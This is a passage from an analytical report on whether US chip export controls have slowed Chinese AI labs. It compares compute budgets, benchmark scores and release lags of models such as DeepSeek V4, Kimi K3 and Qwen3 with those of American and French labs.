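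That is close to the average lag Epoch AI measured. If Chinese labs had equally good training recipes and a tenth of the computing, one would therefore expect a lag of seven months, so a lag of that size doesn't show that computing matters little.

The same arithmetic shows why the controls' effect is so hard to find in this record. If a rule halved the computing used in every Chinese training run, the lag would grow by a little over two months, which is less than the difference between CAISI's and AISI's estimates of the lag for 2026. This figure depends on Chinese and American computing continuing to grow at the same rate. It also leaves out the experiments a lab would lose, which could set the lab back further over several years. It is based on four models, and the score of the smallest Llama is very uncertain.

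### Substitutes for a China without controls

Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls would need a long record from before they began. The first rule took effect in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so Chinese labs have built almost all of their chatbots under some form of restriction.

Chinese labs' lag behind US labs shrank after the stricter rule of October 2023. Alibaba needed 15 months to roughly match GPT-4 with Qwen2-72B, while DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 came within a point of OpenAI's o1 less than six months after o1's release. The stricter rule can hardly have caused this. In 2023 Chinese labs were still new to large language models, and they later had published designs, reasoning methods and stronger models to learn from.

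Mistral, a French company with little computing, offers another comparison. It can buy any Nvidia chip it can pay for, but has far less money than OpenAI or Google. Its Mistral Large 2 took 2.7 times as much computing to train as Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released two months later, and scored a point lower. Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9, while a Qwen3 model released the week before scored 139.4. A lab can evidently fall behind the American leaders without any export controls. But Mistral is only one company, and it did not intend Medium 3 to be the largest model it could train.

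At the end of 2025, Chinese labs that had Nvidia chips abroad had no clear lead over those that didn't. Alibaba and Moonshot had such chips, while DeepSeek trained V3 on its own H800s. Their best models were almost level, with 145.3 points for Qwen3-Max, 145.1 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 144.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. By July 2026 Moonshot was ahead, and Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called its K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. K3 relied on rented chips, so access abroad may have begun to matter more as models grew. But K3 also came out three months after DeepSeek's V4, which might explain some of its lead, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether V4's chips were legal, smuggled or both.

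### Delays, stockpiles and leaks

A chip rule affects models only after a long delay, because a lab has to buy and install chips, run experiments and train a model before releasing it. Labs can also keep using the chips they already have. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it fourteen months after the United States announced the ban on their sale, and the company may still have used chips of that generation for V4.

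The last column of the table is a rough estimate of when each rule could first have a visible effect.

| Rule | What labs could still use | First models affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, faster chips | H800s already in China, H20s, rented chips | 2025 |
| December 2024, high-bandwidth memory | Stockpiled memory, which Huawei should use up in 2026 | 2027 |
| November 2026, rented chips | Existing data centres, at least until February 2027 | Second half of 2027 |

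Each new rule therefore comes before the last one has had its full effect. A model from early 2026 reflects the chips of 2023, the training methods of 2025 and any computing the lab rented in between. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, at least two rules could be responsible, as could the loss of distillation.

If Chinese companies got half of their computing from rented and smuggled chips, the record of models shows the effect of controls that they partly avoided. We can't tell from that record what strict enforcement would have done.

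A related problem is that Chinese models draw on American contributions. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China produces with its own computing, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. The lag between Chinese and American models reflects both. If American labs slowed down or protected their models better, the American contribution would shrink by an unknown amount.

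### Whether the gap will widen

Many supporters of the controls expect the gap to grow. The Decoder reports that a week before K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of the export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. It quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu, now Z.ai, as saying that the gap may be "actually widening".

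Moonshot's K3 report, as summarized by genaiassembling in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, similarly warns that open models will fall further behind the best closed ones if their developers keep refining models of about the same size instead of scaling up pre-training.

Until the summer of 2026, the lag in months gave this view little support. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The jump in American scores since then is better evidence. If Chinese models kept improving by 14 points a year while American ones improved by 20, the gap would grow by 6 points a year, almost as much as the entire gap in early 2026. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Chinese models have trailed by as much as 14 months in the past.

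### Whether a small gap means the controls failed

Others conclude from K3 that the controls have failed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce wrote in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* that the gap was down to "a matter of weeks". According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that export controls and the huge investments in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

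A small gap is weak evidence for this view. A tenfold shortage of training compute may put a lab only seven or eight months behind, and without the controls Chinese labs might have been level with American ones or ahead. K3 is especially weak evidence because the rules did not yet cover the chips that Moonshot rented abroad.

Supporters of the controls attribute much of the catch-up to capabilities taken from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made this argument in November, and Anthropic made it in July when it called for tighter export controls, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If they are right, the lag is weak evidence about whether the chip controls work. But their argument also implies that controls on chips alone did not keep the gap from closing.

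### Whether the controls mainly limit experiments and users

The controls may harm research and the service for users more than final training runs. The record fits the claim about research. OpenAI had 85 times as many chips in 2025 as Liang reported for DeepSeek a year later, but training GPT-5 took only about seven times as much computing as training V4-Pro. Chinese labs seem to give priority to their final runs and use less computing elsewhere. Lambert recalls that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to work with.

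Sources disagree about how much of Chinese labs' computing goes to serving customers. Lin said it takes most of the labs' computing, while Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that AI caught on later in China, which leaves a larger share for training. The two claims may refer to different companies, since Alibaba has a large cloud business and Moonshot doesn't. Prices don't point to a severe shortage. CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. However, an efficient design or fierce competition could keep prices low even when chips are scarce.

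### Whether money is the main limit

Of the rival explanations, differences in capital are the hardest to rule out from the record. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. No change in the export rules would have given those two companies Anthropic's budget. Mistral's position also supports this explanation.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the largest companies. If money had been the main limit, Alibaba and Tencent should have pulled far ahead of the start-ups, but Moonshot and DeepSeek have kept up with Alibaba with a fraction of its wealth. Neither money nor the number of chips explains that, so skill must matter a good deal. The clearest case in which chips were a tighter limit than money came in November 2026, when Tencent expected delays to its next models only months after almost tripling its capital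 spending.
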